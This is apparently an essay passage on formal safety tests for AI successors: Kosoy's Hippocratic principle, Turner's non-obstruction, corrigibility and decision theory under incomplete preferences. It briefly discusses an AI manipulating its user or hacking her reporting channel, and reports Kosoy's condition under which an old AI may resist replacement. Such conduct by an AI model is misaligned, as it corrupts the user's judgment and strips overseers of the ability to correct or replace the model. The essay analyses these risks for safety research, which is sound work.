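The formula treats luck within a universe differently, because it averages over that luck before taking the positive part. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of gaining one point and a 10% chance of losing two. If both outcomes are possible within a single universe, the plan gains 0.7 points on average and passes. If the designer instead models the outcomes as two universes, the shortfall is 0.2 and the plan fails. Whether the same gamble passes can therefore depend on a modelling choice unrelated to the user's preferences.

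### From delegating to helping

An AI that always delegates, leaving every action to the user, passes because the difference is zero in every universe. Like a successor that copies its predecessor, it is safe by this standard but useless. Kosoy therefore sketches a protocol, Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, under which the AI can do better.

The user works on a task that either succeeds or fails, such as building a defence against malign AI. She keeps reporting her timeline, meaning her probabilities of success and failure over time if she continues alone. An AI that made her reports as optimistic as possible might do so by manipulating her or hacking the input channel. Kosoy counts any such corruption as failure, and limits the risk by having the AI quantilise, which means choosing from the best fraction φ of the things the user herself might do, as judged by how optimistic she will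 be afterwards. If the user's own policy leads to corruption with probability δ, the AI's policy does so with probability at most δ/φ.

In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes considers a user who is 99% sure she won't fail within the next hour. If she is well calibrated, her own policy has at most a 1% chance of leading to disaster in that hour. The AI draws five samples from its model of what she might do and picks the one it expects to leave her most optimistic. At worst, it picks a disastrous sample whenever there is one, which raises the risk to at most 5%. The rest of the time, it probably does better than she would have.

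Whether this is worthwhile depends on the size of the improvement. Suppose she gives herself a 20% chance of eventual success, and an hour of the AI's choices would raise it to 22% if nothing goes wrong. Even with the full 5% risk, her chance would be 0.95 × 22%, or 20.9%, so the AI may act. If the hour would raise her chance only to 21%, the result could be as low as 19.95%, so the AI should delegate. After the hour, the AI repeats the calculation.

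The calculation works only because it uses the chance of failing soon. Byrnes's earlier summary assumed the user was 99% confident of eventual success. Kosoy replied that people typically want an AI's help with tasks that are hard for them, so their chance of succeeding alone is usually low. If the user has a 90% chance of eventually failing, five samples give an upper bound of 450%, which rules nothing out, and most plans that end with a report of success might have corrupted the report. Byrnes then marked his summary as not quite right and corrected it to use the risk within the next hour. The protocol itself didn't change, because Kosoy's original description had already relied on short-term failure.

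Another commenter worried that many small steps of this kind could still lead the user to whatever outcome the AI was aiming for. Kosoy answered that at each step the AI aims only for a good evaluation from the user at the end of that step, and doesn't pursue a long-term goal of its own. The commenter accepted this, but noted that the protocol then depends heavily on the user's estimates. The protocol also rules out plans that the user would almost never have come up with alone, which Kosoy calls "the price of safety". She offers the protocol only as proof that a Hippocratic AI can do better than delegate, and thinks that stronger assumptions about the user might allow better strategies.

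### Non-obstruction

Alex Turner's rule starts from a set *S* of goals that a person might have. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to *S* if switching it on doesn't reduce what she could achieve for any of them:

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal *P* in *S*

V_P(on) is the expected payoff if she switches the AI on and then pursues *P* as well as she actually can, mistakes included. V_P(off) is the expected payoff if she leaves the AI off and pursues *P* in the same way. Turner allows a small tolerance in the inequality.

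He illustrates the rule with a small game. Without the AI, the person can have donuts or dogs. When the AI is on, it chooses pancakes, donuts or dogs, and she has no further move. If it always chooses pancakes, it obstructs anyone who would rather have donuts or dogs. If it always chooses donuts or always chooses dogs, it obstructs anyone who prefers the other. Every fixed choice therefore obstructs someone. An AI that let the person choose would obstruct no one, because her choice would depend on what she wanted.

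This makes the rule more demanding than the earlier garden comparisons, where the baseline was (5, 5) at every weight. Suppose the old gardener can produce any combination of vegetables and flowers that adds up to ten points. If she cared only about vegetables, she would get (10, 0). A successor who always gets (7, 6) obstructs that goal because it yields only seven points of vegetables, even though (7, 6) is better than (5, 5) under every utility function in the set. A successor who can produce any combination adding up to thirteen points, and follows her instructions, obstructs none of these goals. The baseline in the Hippocratic formula also changes with the user's values, because her policy πᵘ_υ can differ between universes.

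Turner uses non-obstruction to explain why people might want an AI to be corrigible. Turner sees the ability to correct an AI mainly as a means to non-obstruction, since nobody knows in advance exactly which goals the AI will have to serve. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a corrigible agent as one that follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. They also analyse non-obstruction, and show that their own formal property, shutdown instructability, implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, retention of human autonomy and avoidance of harm to the user.

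In a related claim, Kosoy says that if a user wants to replace a Hippocratic AI with a better-informed version, the old AI may resist only if it can conclude with high confidence, and not just on average, that resisting is harmless. If the user's preferences had a gap between keeping the old AI and replacing it, the permissive test would let the old AI resist, but the strict test would not, because she would replace the AI if it left her alone. The strict test's bias towards the baseline is an advantage here.

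Kosoy assumes that the AI has some reliable information about the user's policy and preferences. Byrnes suspects that Kosoy's argument hides the hard part of the problem, although he admits that he can't point to a particular flaw. Kosoy replies by comparing the argument to a proof in cryptography, which covers every possible attack within the model's assumptions without listing them.

### Which goals count, and what happens to the rest

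Kosoy accepts that the two rules are similar. She describes a Hippocratic AI as "continuously non-obstructive" towards the utility functions and priors that the user could plausibly have, given what the AI knows. "Continuously" means that at any moment, not just at the start, one can compare leaving the AI on with turning it off.

Non-obstruction rejects a plan that obstructs any goal in *S*, however unlikely that goal is to be the user's, while the Hippocratic principle weights each goal by its probability. The plan that changed the three value functions by +4, +1 and −2 obstructs the third, so it fails Turner's rule whenever *S* includes that function. It passes Kosoy's rule at a bound of 0.05 if the third function's probability is 2.5% or less.

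Neither rule protects anything outside its set. If *S* leaves out the third function, the plan is non-obstructive even if it lowers that function's score by two thousand points. Some omissions are deliberate. Turner leaves out the goal that nobody should ever switch on an AI, which every AI obstructs, and would be happy for an AI to obstruct people who want to torture others. But a user is also unprotected if *S* leaves out their real values, or if the AI's prior gives those values a probability of zero. Adding more goals to *S* makes such an omission less likely but also makes the rule harder to pass.

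Another difference is that non-obstruction depends on what would actually happen, whereas the Hippocratic principle depends on the AI's prior and the user's point of view. Turner acknowledges that his definition of non-obstruction therefore gives some odd results. If switching on a friendly AI set off a nuclear bomb through a chain of events that nobody could foresee, the AI would count as obstructive. But an AI that killed everyone would not count as obstructive if an unfriendly AI was about to do the same. The Hippocratic principle avoids the first result but not the second, because if the user is almost certain to fail alone, the AI is allowed to fail almost as often.

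### When the user's values give no answer

Both rules compare numbers. V_υ gives every state a value in every universe, and each goal in *S* gives every outcome a payoff. The user's preferences are therefore complete within one universe or for one goal.

Non-obstruction can represent preference gaps only as disagreement between the functions. If *S* is the old gardener's utility set, that disagreement counts as failure under non-obstruction, as it does under the strict test. However, Turner assumes that one of the goals is the person's true one and that we don't know which. He accepts that non-obstruction may not make sense for someone whose goal no payoff function can represent.

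The Hippocratic formula also needs probabilities. If the old gardener has no exact weight, these probabilities don't describe any fact, and the result depends on how the designer writes down the gardener's preferences. Suppose the successor gets (11, 1) and the baseline is (5, 5) whatever the gardener's weight. If the AI spreads its probability evenly over all weights from 0.3 to 0.7, the shortfall is 0.125. If it considers only the two extreme weights, each with probability one half, the shortfall is 0.5. Both sets of weights represent the same preferences, but at a bound of 0.2 the successor passes with the first set and fails with the second.

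The scale of each function matters too. Dividing the third value function in the earlier example by ten cuts the shortfall from 0.2 to 0.02, so the plan passes. When ε is zero, neither the probabilities nor the scales matter, as long as every function keeps a positive probability. So if someone's preferences have real gaps, only this strict version of the formula depends on her preferences alone.

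V_υ is undefined for an option the user has no concepts to describe, so the formula gives no result until somebody supplies a value. Delegating still passes, because the two policies are then identical and the difference is zero whatever value anyone supplies. The timeline protocol has the same problem, because the user must still report how likely she is to succeed. If she can't say whether a garden full of tomatoes would be a success, any probability she reports won't show that she can't.

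### Moves the user cannot judge

One commenter on Kosoy's proposal objected that the principle seems to require a kind of monotonicity. The AI would have to achieve superhuman results while passing only through states that people recognise as good, never through ones they find weird, scary or impossible to evaluate. The formula supports this reading because it applies at every *T*, including points halfway through a plan.

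The commenter's example was chess, where computers beat people partly by making moves that many people think are bad. Suppose an AI playing for the user gives up its queen to force a win twelve moves later. The user, who can't see the win, thinks her chance of winning has dropped from 50% to 5%. If we measure the result by her estimate just after the sacrifice, the AI has made things worse by 0.45.

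The commenter could also see chess as support for the principle. It seems possible to build an engine that plays only moves that a given group of people recognise as good, and still beats any of them. But those people might often be wrong about why the moves are good, because computers are so much better at chess. They would often be surprised by how well the moves turned out. A user who is regularly surprised in this way is approving moves she doesn't understand, so her approval is weak evidence that a move is safe.

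Kosoy replied that someone deciding whether to run an AI should maximise expected utility by her own beliefs, and that the difficulty is explaining how this lets her trust an agent smarter than herself. One possible model is that she is good at evaluating plans but bad at finding them, so she can leave the search to the AI. As the commenter had pointed out, this doesn't cover cases where she seems to be bad at evaluating. Kosoy prefers a model in which the user is good at both, but the AI can take actions and make observations that she can't. These observations can include purely logical information, such as the output of a powerful computer. If the user knows that the queen sacrifice came from an exhaustive search of the game tree, she knows that it is good even if she can't follow the reasons, so her estimate goes up after the move.

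Kosoy also describes how an AI following the timeline protocol would play. In each cycle, it would look for a short sequence of moves leading to a position that the user considers good but would need luck to reach alone. Over a whole game, the result would be much better than the user's own play but worse than an unconstrained engine's. Kosoy concedes that such an AI might not compete with an unconstrained, unaligned one, but thinks it might be good enough.

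Her reply works for chess because the user knows she wants to win. Each position has a value even when nobody can calculate it, so the user lacks only information, which a trustworthy search can provide. (Real engines don't search the whole tree, so in practice the user would have to rely on their record.) The old gardener who can't rank tomatoes against potatoes may know exactly what each crop would yield. Telling her that the successor searched every possible planting plan would not help, because the search would need a ranking she doesn't have.

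The commenter agreed that Kosoy's second model was better than the first, but would not want an AI to use it to infer their values. Preference gaps are a good reason for this reluctance. An AI that assumes its user evaluates well and lacks only facts will take her hesitation as a sign that she needs more information. It may then work out what she would choose if she knew more, and act on a preference she doesn't have.

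## A successor whose results are uncertain

Anyone who accepts a successor must do so before seeing its choices. The comparisons so far are mostly between known results, but a tester usually has only a prospect, which is a lottery over possible results. If the predecessor's preferences are complete, this changes little, because the tester can use average scores instead. But if her preferences have gaps, a successor can have a higher average score than the baseline on every one of her utility functions, even though she prefers none of its possible results to the baseline.

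### Better on average, never better in fact

In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman imagines Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks for different reasons and would like more of either. She has no preference between accepting and refusing a trade of two of her marbles for four matchsticks, or a trade of two of her matchsticks for four marbles. Lederman then offers her a coin flip that decides which of the two trades she makes.

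To turn this into a handover, suppose the new gardener will favour either vegetables or flowers, with an even chance of each. If we write results as changes from the baseline, keeping the plot gives (0, 0) and the successor gives (4, −2) or (−2, 4). With weight *w* on vegetables:

- (4, −2) scores 6*w* − 2.
- (−2, 4) scores 4 − 6*w*.
- The average of the two is 1, whatever *w* is.

So the successor passes the strict test on average scores, even if we allow every weight. But (4, −2) scores below zero when *w* is less than one third, and (−2, 4) scores below zero when *w* is more than two thirds. If the old gardener's utility set includes weights in both of these regions, as the range from 0.3 to 0.7 barely does, she prefers neither result to the baseline. The same can happen with a narrower range if the gamble is different. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, an even chance of (10, −9) or (−9, 10)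 passes the test, but she prefers neither result to the baseline.

There is a good argument on each side. Mira values each good linearly, so a tenth marble matters to her as much as a fourth, and she neither likes nor dislikes risk. It seems she should treat the coin flip like its average, a free marble and a free matchstick, which she would gladly take. On the other hand, she doesn't care about coin flips as such. If she prefers this one to what she has, the reason must lie in its prizes, and she prefers neither prize to what she has. Lederman turns this second thought into a principle called *Negative Dominance*:

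If a person prefers one gamble to another, she prefers at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second.

Imagine that the old gardener can keep the plot, hand it to someone certain to get (4, −2), or hand it to someone certain to get (−2, 4). She has no preference among the three. We then offer to choose between the two candidates by tossing a coin. If she goes by averages, she now clearly prefers to hand over the plot, although the only change is that she no longer knows who will get it. Lederman's explanation is that the average does not record that each gain comes with a loss. An even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2) has the same average.

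A tester who accepts Negative Dominance has to treat the coin-flip successor as a preference gap. If it were a tie, the old gardener would prefer the coin flip to a slightly worse baseline, such as (−0.1, −0.1). Negative Dominance rules that out, because she prefers neither result to that baseline either. The successor therefore fails the strict test and passes the permissive one.

### The conflict with Independence

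The use of averages here follows from weaker assumptions, and would be easy to give up if it didn't. Lederman needs only two main assumptions. The first is that a gamble in which only one good varies is exactly as good as its average, which is roughly what it means to value that good linearly and be risk-neutral. The second is Independence, one of the axioms behind utility sets, which says that mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change how they rank.

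1. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) varies only in vegetables and averages zero, so it is as good as the baseline. The same is true of an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
2. Toss a coin to decide which of these two gambles to play. By Independence, the combination is also as good as the baseline. It amounts to rolling a four-sided die with results (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
3. Improve two faces of the die by adding four flower points to (−4, 0) and four vegetable points to (0, −4). The new results are (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, −4). This die is better than the old one, so it is better than the baseline.
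4. Regroup the faces. (−4, 4) and (0, 4) differ only in vegetables, so an even chance of them is as good as (−2, 4). (4, 0) and (4, −4) differ only in flowers, so an even chance of them is as good as (4, −2).
5. By Independence again, the improved die is as good as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2). That coin flip must therefore be better than the baseline.

This contradicts Negative Dominance, since neither result is better than the baseline.

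Changing the details of the example does little to remove the conflict. Lederman (2023) proves in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that the conflict survives if extra units of each good matter less and less, or if the person dislikes risk in gambles over a single good. It also survives if she accepts many trades between the goods, provided there are amounts *a* and *b* for which she can't rank (*a*, −*b*/2) or (−*a*/2, *b*) against the baseline.

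Utility sets satisfy Independence, so anyone who applies the strict test to average scores rejects Negative Dominance, probably without noticing. Kosoy's Hippocratic formula also violates Negative Dominance because it averages over luck within each universe. It would accept the coin-flip successor even with a bound of zero.

The alternative is to give up Independence. Lederman describes a theory that values a gamble at its average only if the person can rank all of its outcomes. It accepts the even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2) but not the even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4), and it is consistent with Negative Dominance. Lederman can't find a good explanation of why Independence should fail at one of the steps above, when each looks harmless. But someone who keeps Independence also has to explain why a person with Mira's preferences must like a gamble for some reason other than its prizes.

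The second explanation is easier if the utility set describes somebody's ignorance. Suppose the old gardener has an exact weight but nobody knows it. The scores of (4, −2) and (−2, 4) add up to 2 at every weight, so at least one result must beat the baseline by a point or more. She can't tell which, but she has an ordinary reason to take the gamble. Lederman sketches a similar explanation for people who, like Broome, attribute apparent gaps to vagueness. If the old gardener has no exact weight, neither explanation is available.

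### Slightly better results in the opposite weather

The baseline was certain in the coin-flip case, but usually it isn't. An uncertain baseline creates a different problem, which Caspar Hare described in 2010 and called opaque sweetening. Suppose that wet and dry summers are equally likely in the garden example, and that scores are now totals instead of changes. The old gardener's vegetables do well in wet summers and her flowers in dry ones. The new gardener plants other varieties, which respond to the weather the opposite way and yield one more point of each good.

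| | Wet summer | Dry summer |
|---|---|---|
| Old gardener | (9, 3) | (3, 9) |
| New gardener | (4, 10) | (10, 4) |

The old gardener prefers (10, 4) to (9, 3) and (4, 10) to (3, 9). Because her weights range from 0.3 to 0.7, she can't rank either vegetable year against either flower year. Should she prefer the handover?

One answer comes from *stochastic dominance*. A prospect stochastically dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to yield something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to do so. Both gardeners offer an even chance of a vegetable year or a flower year, but each kind of year is better with the new gardener, so the new gardener's prospect dominates. Lederman notes that the standard definition needs some repair when preferences are incomplete. The repaired version pairs equally likely outcomes from the two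 prospects and requires the dominant prospect's outcome to be at least as good in each pair. The new gardener's prospect meets this requirement too, since (10, 4) can be paired with (9, 3) and (4, 10) with (3, 9).

The other answer comes from comparing the gardeners state by state, where a state is a way the uncertain event could turn out. In a wet summer the old gardener would compare (4, 10) with (9, 3), and in a dry one (10, 4) with (3, 9). She has no preference in either case, so she need not prefer the new gardener, according to a principle called *Statewise Maximality* in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025).

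Both answers agree about *state-by-state dominance*, where one prospect is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. They differ only when the outcomes can't be ranked in any state. Statewise Maximality is also stronger than Negative Dominance, which applies only if no outcome of the first prospect is better than any outcome of the second, even when the outcomes come from different states. In the garden example, (10, 4) is better than (9, 3), so Negative Dominance doesn't rule out the handover. A tester can consistently accept this successor and reject the coin-flip one.

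**The argument for stochastic dominance.** Francis and Gustafsson's positive argument starts from a modest premise. If one result is at least as good as another in every way the person cares about, it makes no difference to her which of two equally likely states goes with which result. Let V be the vegetable year (9, 3), F the flower year (3, 9) and R a ruined plot, (0, 0). Everyone can agree that an even chance of V or R is just as good if the two swap places, and likewise for F and R. The argument extends this to V and F, which she can't rank. It uses transitivity and the *Sure-Thing Principle*, by which she can ignore any state where two gambles have the same result. Consider four gambles over three equally likely kinds of summer:

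| | Wet | Mixed | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | V | F | R |
| Gamble 2 | R | F | V |
| Gamble 3 | F | R | V |
| Gamble 4 | F | V | R |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by a swap of R with V or F, so the old gardener should be indifferent between neighbours in the table. By transitivity, she should be indifferent between Gambles 1 and 4. Both yield R in a dry summer, so she can ignore dry summers, and the two gambles then differ only by a swap of V and F. In the original case, she should therefore be indifferent between her own prospect and one with the weather reversed, (3, 9) when wet and (9, 3) when dry. The new gardener does better than that reversed prospect in both kinds of summer, so by transitivity the old gardener should prefer the new gardener's prospect to her own.

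Francis and Gustafsson admit that the premise is close to stochastic dominance itself. But it covers only results that can be ranked, and nobody had raised doubts about those cases. Denying the premise would mean giving up almost all reasoning from probabilities alone.

**The case for comparing states.** Statewise Maximality is appealing because the old gardener can know now that, whatever the weather turns out to be, she won't prefer the new gardener's result once she learns the weather. It seems wrong to require her to prefer the handover today when a better-informed version of herself is certain not to. Miriam Schoenfield, whose argument Lederman reports, objects that stochastic dominance requires choices that we are certain will bring no improvement in value, and calls this an "expected-value fetish". Hare himself cautiously sided with prospectism, the view that one should choose by the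 probabilities of the outcomes. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019), Doody finds too quick the complaint that prospectism can require an option that is no better however the world turns out, but raises other problems for prospectism.

Francis and Gustafsson reply that nobody can defer to a better-informed self in every respect. Suppose one applicant will deliver an extra meal in wet summers and another will deliver it in dry summers. Once the old gardener knows the weather, she will certainly not be indifferent between them, but she should be indifferent now. So a defender has to explain why she may adopt her later self's lack of a preference but not her later self's lack of indifference.

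They also think that caring about the goods themselves is reason enough for the old gardener to hand over. The new gardener's vegetables are five points worse in a wet summer and seven points better in a dry one, while the flowers are seven points better in a wet summer and five points worse in a dry one. Each good is better on average, so the old gardener has to care only about vegetables and flowers, not about averages for their own sake.

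This last argument also supports the coin-flip successor, and Francis and Gustafsson accept that. They compare a job that offers $160,000 a year and 35 days of vacation with an even chance of $100,000 and 55 days or $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values both goods linearly would presumably prefer the certain offer to the gamble, even if she prefers it to neither of the two possible packages. Each side accuses the other of a fetish, that is, of valuing something nobody really cares about. Francis and Gustafsson think Negative Dominance involves one because it makes people care about overall rankings instead of salary and vacation.

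The dispute over Negative Dominance looks open, but Statewise Maximality faces more serious problems. Lederman compares an even chance of (−4, 0) or (4, 0) with a gamble that yields (0, −2) and (0, 4) in the same two states. The first averages (0, 0) and the second (0, 1). Each puts only one good at risk, so a person should value both gambles at their averages and prefer the second. But the second differs from the first by (4, −2) in one state and (−4, 4) in the other. She can't rank either difference, so Statewise Maximality lets her choose the first. Hare set out and rejected the best-developed theory that respects the principle. That theory even allows Mira to turn down a coin flip that wins her a hundred matchsticks or loses her one. If a test let a predecessor refuse a successor on those terms, it would hardly test whether the successor makes things worse.

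### Two people and one coin

When the predecessor or principal is a group, there is an argument that it was a mistake to allow preference gaps at all. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024; retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* in a 2025 version) starts with two lives, an artist's life *a* and a banker's life *b*. There is a preference gap between them, which remains even if we replace *a* with a slightly better artist's life, *a*⁺. A coin flip will decide which lives two people lead.

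| Lottery 1 | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | *a* | *b* |
| Person 2 | *b* | *a* |

| Lottery 2 | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | *a*⁺ | *b* |
| Person 2 | *a*⁺ | *b* |

Lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker. Lottery 2 produces either two slightly happier artists or two bankers. To rank two happier artists above an artist and a banker, we would need to rank *a*⁺ above *b* for at least one person, and we can't. To rank two bankers above an artist and a banker, we would need to rank *b* above *a*, and we can't do that either. So no outcome of Lottery 2 is better overall than any outcome of Lottery 1, and by Negative Dominance, Lottery 2 isn't better.

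Lottery 2 is better for each person, however, because it gives them an even chance of *a*⁺ or *b*, whereas Lottery 1 gives them an even chance of *a* or *b*. Tarsney and colleagues propose a principle, *Personal Good*, which cautiously extends to lotteries the idea that what is better for everyone is better. It applies only if each person is equally likely to exist in both lotteries. One lottery is then better overall if each person's prospect in it stochastically dominates or matches their prospect in the other, and dominates for at least one person. Lottery 2 is therefore better overall.

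Negative Dominance and Personal Good can't both hold if *a* and *b* are incomparable. Tarsney and colleagues find both principles very plausible, so they reject the incomparability. They extend the argument to other cases where philosophers have claimed incomparability, such as comparing larger populations with smaller ones, or total welfare with equality.

Someone who believes in gaps can reject one of the principles instead. Some egalitarians already reject principles like Personal Good, but Tarsney and colleagues think it is more natural to reject Negative Dominance, especially for people who understand a gap as indeterminacy between several complete rankings. To see why, suppose each ranking gives every life a number and adds the numbers up. Lottery 1 always totals *a* + *b*. Lottery 2 totals either 2*a*⁺ or 2*b*, with an average of *a*⁺ + *b*. Lottery 2's average is therefore higher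 by *a*⁺ − *a* on every ranking, however the ranking compares artists with bankers.

This approach requires giving up Statewise Maximality, which implies Negative Dominance and is accepted by several prominent defenders of gaps. But the approach does have a worked-out theory. In *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024) apply utility sets to whole populations. They show that utility sets, combined with a principle much like Personal Good and some basic axioms, lead to one specific family of utilitarian theories.

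Lederman, writing alone, draws the weaker conclusion that the puzzle of the marbles and matchsticks should make us somewhat more confident that preferences must be complete. But gambles may just be harder to rank than the things they yield. Many people doubt that there is a single fact about which of two casino bets is worth more, yet they can still compare two bundles of one-dollar bills by counting.

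Even the stronger conclusion is about which outcomes are better, while a never-worse test uses the predecessor's actual preferences. The old gardener's preferences may have gaps whether or not they should.

### Accepting in advance and auditing afterwards

After the handover, an auditor may want to compare what the successor achieved with what the predecessor would have achieved in the same circumstances. This comparison can give a different answer from a test done before the handover, even if everyone was honest and all the probabilities were right. The third successor in the table below has the same chances as the second, but its results match the old gardener's pattern across wet and dry summers. All the entries use the strict test.

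| Successor | In advance, by average score | In advance, by stochastic dominance | In advance, state by state | Audit of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −2) or (−2, 4), against a certain (0, 0) | passes | fails | fails | always fails |
| (4, 10) when wet, (10, 4) when dry, against (9, 3) and (3, 9) | passes | passes | fails | always fails |
| (10, 4) when wet, (4, 10) when dry, against (9, 3) and (3, 9) | passes | passes | passes | always passes |

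A designer who accepts the second successor by stochastic dominance and then audits each year strictly should expect it to fail. The audit also creates a bad incentive, because a successor that expects it has a reason to copy its predecessor's habits. The second and third gardeners offer the same chances of the same harvests, but only the one who plants varieties like the old gardener's will pass.

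One remedy is to require state-by-state dominance in advance. Every successor that passes will then also pass the audit, but the designer has to reject the second gardener and needs to know what the old gardener would have harvested in each kind of summer. Stochastic dominance requires knowing only how often she would have had each kind of harvest, which her records might show. The other remedy is to audit the prospect instead of the result, by checking whether good vegetable years and good flower years occur as often as the tester expected, though a single year provides almost no evidence of this.

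The permissive audit passes all three successors whatever their results, but it can fail a successor that the strict test accepted in advance. Lederman constructs a gamble which, with suitable numbers, has a 52% chance of (0, 0) and a 24% chance each of (9, −3) and (−3, 9), against a baseline of (1, 1). The gamble averages 1.44 on both goods, so it passes the strict test by average score at every weight. But 52% of the time its result is worse than the baseline on both goods, and even a permissive audit fails it. The rest of the time there is no verdict. A designer who also insisted on Negative Dominance would reject the gamble, because the predecessor prefers none of its possible results to (1, 1).

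An auditor might try to do better by setting aside the years without a verdict and counting the rest. Francis and Gustafsson show where this leads. Suppose three successors face three equally likely kinds of summer:

| | Wet | Mixed | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First successor | (10, 4) | (3, 9) | (9, 3) |
| Second successor | (9, 3) | (10, 4) | (3, 9) |
| Third successor | (3, 9) | (9, 3) | (10, 4) |

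The first beats the second in wet summers, and the two cannot be ranked in other summers. The second beats the third in mixed summers, and the third beats the first in dry ones. The auditor would rank the three in a circle, although their chances are identical.

The result also depends on the time between audits. Suppose the coin-flip successor runs the plot for many years, flipping a coin each year, and the old gardener cares only about the totals. Over ten years, both totals are at least as high as the baseline if four to six of the years are vegetable years, which has a probability of about 66%. Over thirty years, the probability that both totals are at least as high as the baseline is about 96%. The successor therefore fails every annual audit but will very likely pass a single audit of all thirty years. Negative Dominance no longer rules it out, since the old gardener prefers many of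 the possible thirty-year totals to the baseline.

This depends on the coin flips being separate. If a single flip decides whether the new gardener has a lasting taste for vegetables or for flowers, the thirty-year total is either (120, −60) or (−60, 120), and the gardener is as certain to fail the longer audit as the annual one. A single flip seems the more likely pattern for an AI successor whose training leaves it with an undetected, fixed tendency, since that tendency would affect all of its decisions.

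## Successors that fill the gaps in their predecessor's preferences

As the switch from potatoes to tomatoes and back showed, a plot can get worse under the permissive test when successors fill the same preference gap in opposite ways. Suppose the old gardener would get (6, 3), with vegetables listed first and the weight *w* on vegetables ranging from 0.3 to 0.7 as before. The first successor likes flowers and gets (3, 6). The second likes vegetables but has less skill, and gets (5, 2). By the old gardener's standard, the first change adds 3 − 6*w* to the score, which is positive if *w* is below one half, and the second adds 6*w* − 4, which is positive if *w* is above two thirds. Some weights in the range meet each condition, so each successor passes the permissive test against the gardener before, but the plot ends up one point worse on both goods.

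The strict test stops this at the first handover, and comparison with the original baseline stops it at the second. But the baseline comparison can miss a decline. If the last gardener got (3, 5), she would pass against the baseline of (6, 3), since the change adds 2 − 5*w*, even though the plot was yielding (3, 6) just before she came. To prevent every such decline, the tester has to reject any result that is worse than even one earlier gardener's, and the list of results to compare against grows with each handover.

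The strict test needs no list, but it can block a good chain as well as a bad one. Suppose a third gardener could get (7, 4) with the help of bees that came for the second gardener's flowers. The old gardener prefers (7, 4) to (6, 3) at every weight, so a tester who judged the two handovers together would accept them. But the strict test rejects the move to (3, 6). It would also reject the move from (3, 6) to (7, 4), which changes the score by 6*w* − 2 and so lowers it if *w* is below one third.

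Decision theorists study both patterns as *money pumps*, series of choices in which a person's preferences let her end up with something worse than she could have had. In one, she swaps A for B and then B for a worse version of A. In the other, she keeps A, although taking B would have led to a better version of A.

### A committee that gains by giving up its vetoes

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that the second kind of loss gives an agent with preference gaps a reason to fill them. They picture the agent as a committee whose members each have a complete ranking and a veto, so the agent makes a change only if every member prefers it. In their example, the committee is the two of them, John and David, sharing a pizza. They start with cheese and get three offers to swap their current topping for a randomly chosen one.

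| Topping | John's utility | David's utility | Chance of ending with it, with vetoes | Chance with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But when they have mushroom, John vetoes anchovy, and when they have anchovy, David vetoes pepperoni. So before the offers begin, they sign a contract in which John agrees to let them swap mushroom for anchovy, and David agrees to let them swap anchovy for pepperoni.

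One of these swaps might happen much more often than the other, and then one person would lose while the other gained. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. Each person gives up his veto with some probability, and they set the two probabilities so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before.

The percentages in the table assume that each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. With both vetoes, John and David end up with anchovy 16.8% of the time. This rises to 22.4% if only John gives up his veto, and falls to 15.2% if both do. To keep anchovy at 16.8%, John should give up his veto for certain and David should give up his with probability 7/9. The contract then moves 4.8 percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni and leaves the other toppings' probabilities unchanged, which raises each person's average utility from 3.024 to 3.072.

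The gain is small, but it requires only that both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If both gave up their vetoes for certain, whether David gained would depend on how much he likes anchovy. He would still gain with the utilities in the table, but he would lose if anchovy were worth 10 to him instead of 3.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that the same trick works whenever an agent prefers B to A and can't rank C against either, which is the pattern the small-improvement test detects. An agent without this pattern already behaves as if it had a single utility function. They conclude that agents with preference gaps will tend to fill them, but they give only the core idea of the argument and leave it to someone else to make it rigorous. Four years earlier, Wentworth had argued that nothing was wrong with such a committee.

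They also point out some weaknesses. John and David need similar beliefs about which offers are coming, or they may not find probabilities that suit them both. The pair also behave oddly, because they think about the future when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this makes sense if somebody who does think about the future designs the trader beforehand. A predecessor building its successor is in that position.

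If the argument is right, a predecessor may welcome a successor with preferences the predecessor never had. Once both vetoes are gone, the committee ranks the toppings as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese, which is neither John's ranking nor David's. Given the odds, both men still want the committee to act on that ranking.

Whether this successor passes the strict test depends on what the tester compares. Its prospect is better for both people, by average utility and by stochastic dominance. But the single swap from mushroom to anchovy fails the test, and the result may fail an audit. For example, if the three offers are mushroom, anchovy and cheese, the old committee eats mushroom and the new one eats anchovy, which John likes less.

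The argument also doesn't determine which successor the predecessor will welcome. When the predecessor's preferences have many gaps, there are many ways to fill them, and Wentworth and Lorell leave the choice to bargaining. Two successors could each be an improvement and still disagree about how to rank options the predecessor left unranked.

### Avoiding the losses without filling the gaps

In a reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the argument considers only one way to choose with incomplete preferences. John and David lose out because they apply their vetoes to one swap at a time. Thornley proposes a different rule, which he calls the Caprice Rule:

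An agent should not make a series of trades if another available series leads to an outcome at least as good by every utility function and better by at least one. It should choose arbitrarily among the remaining series.

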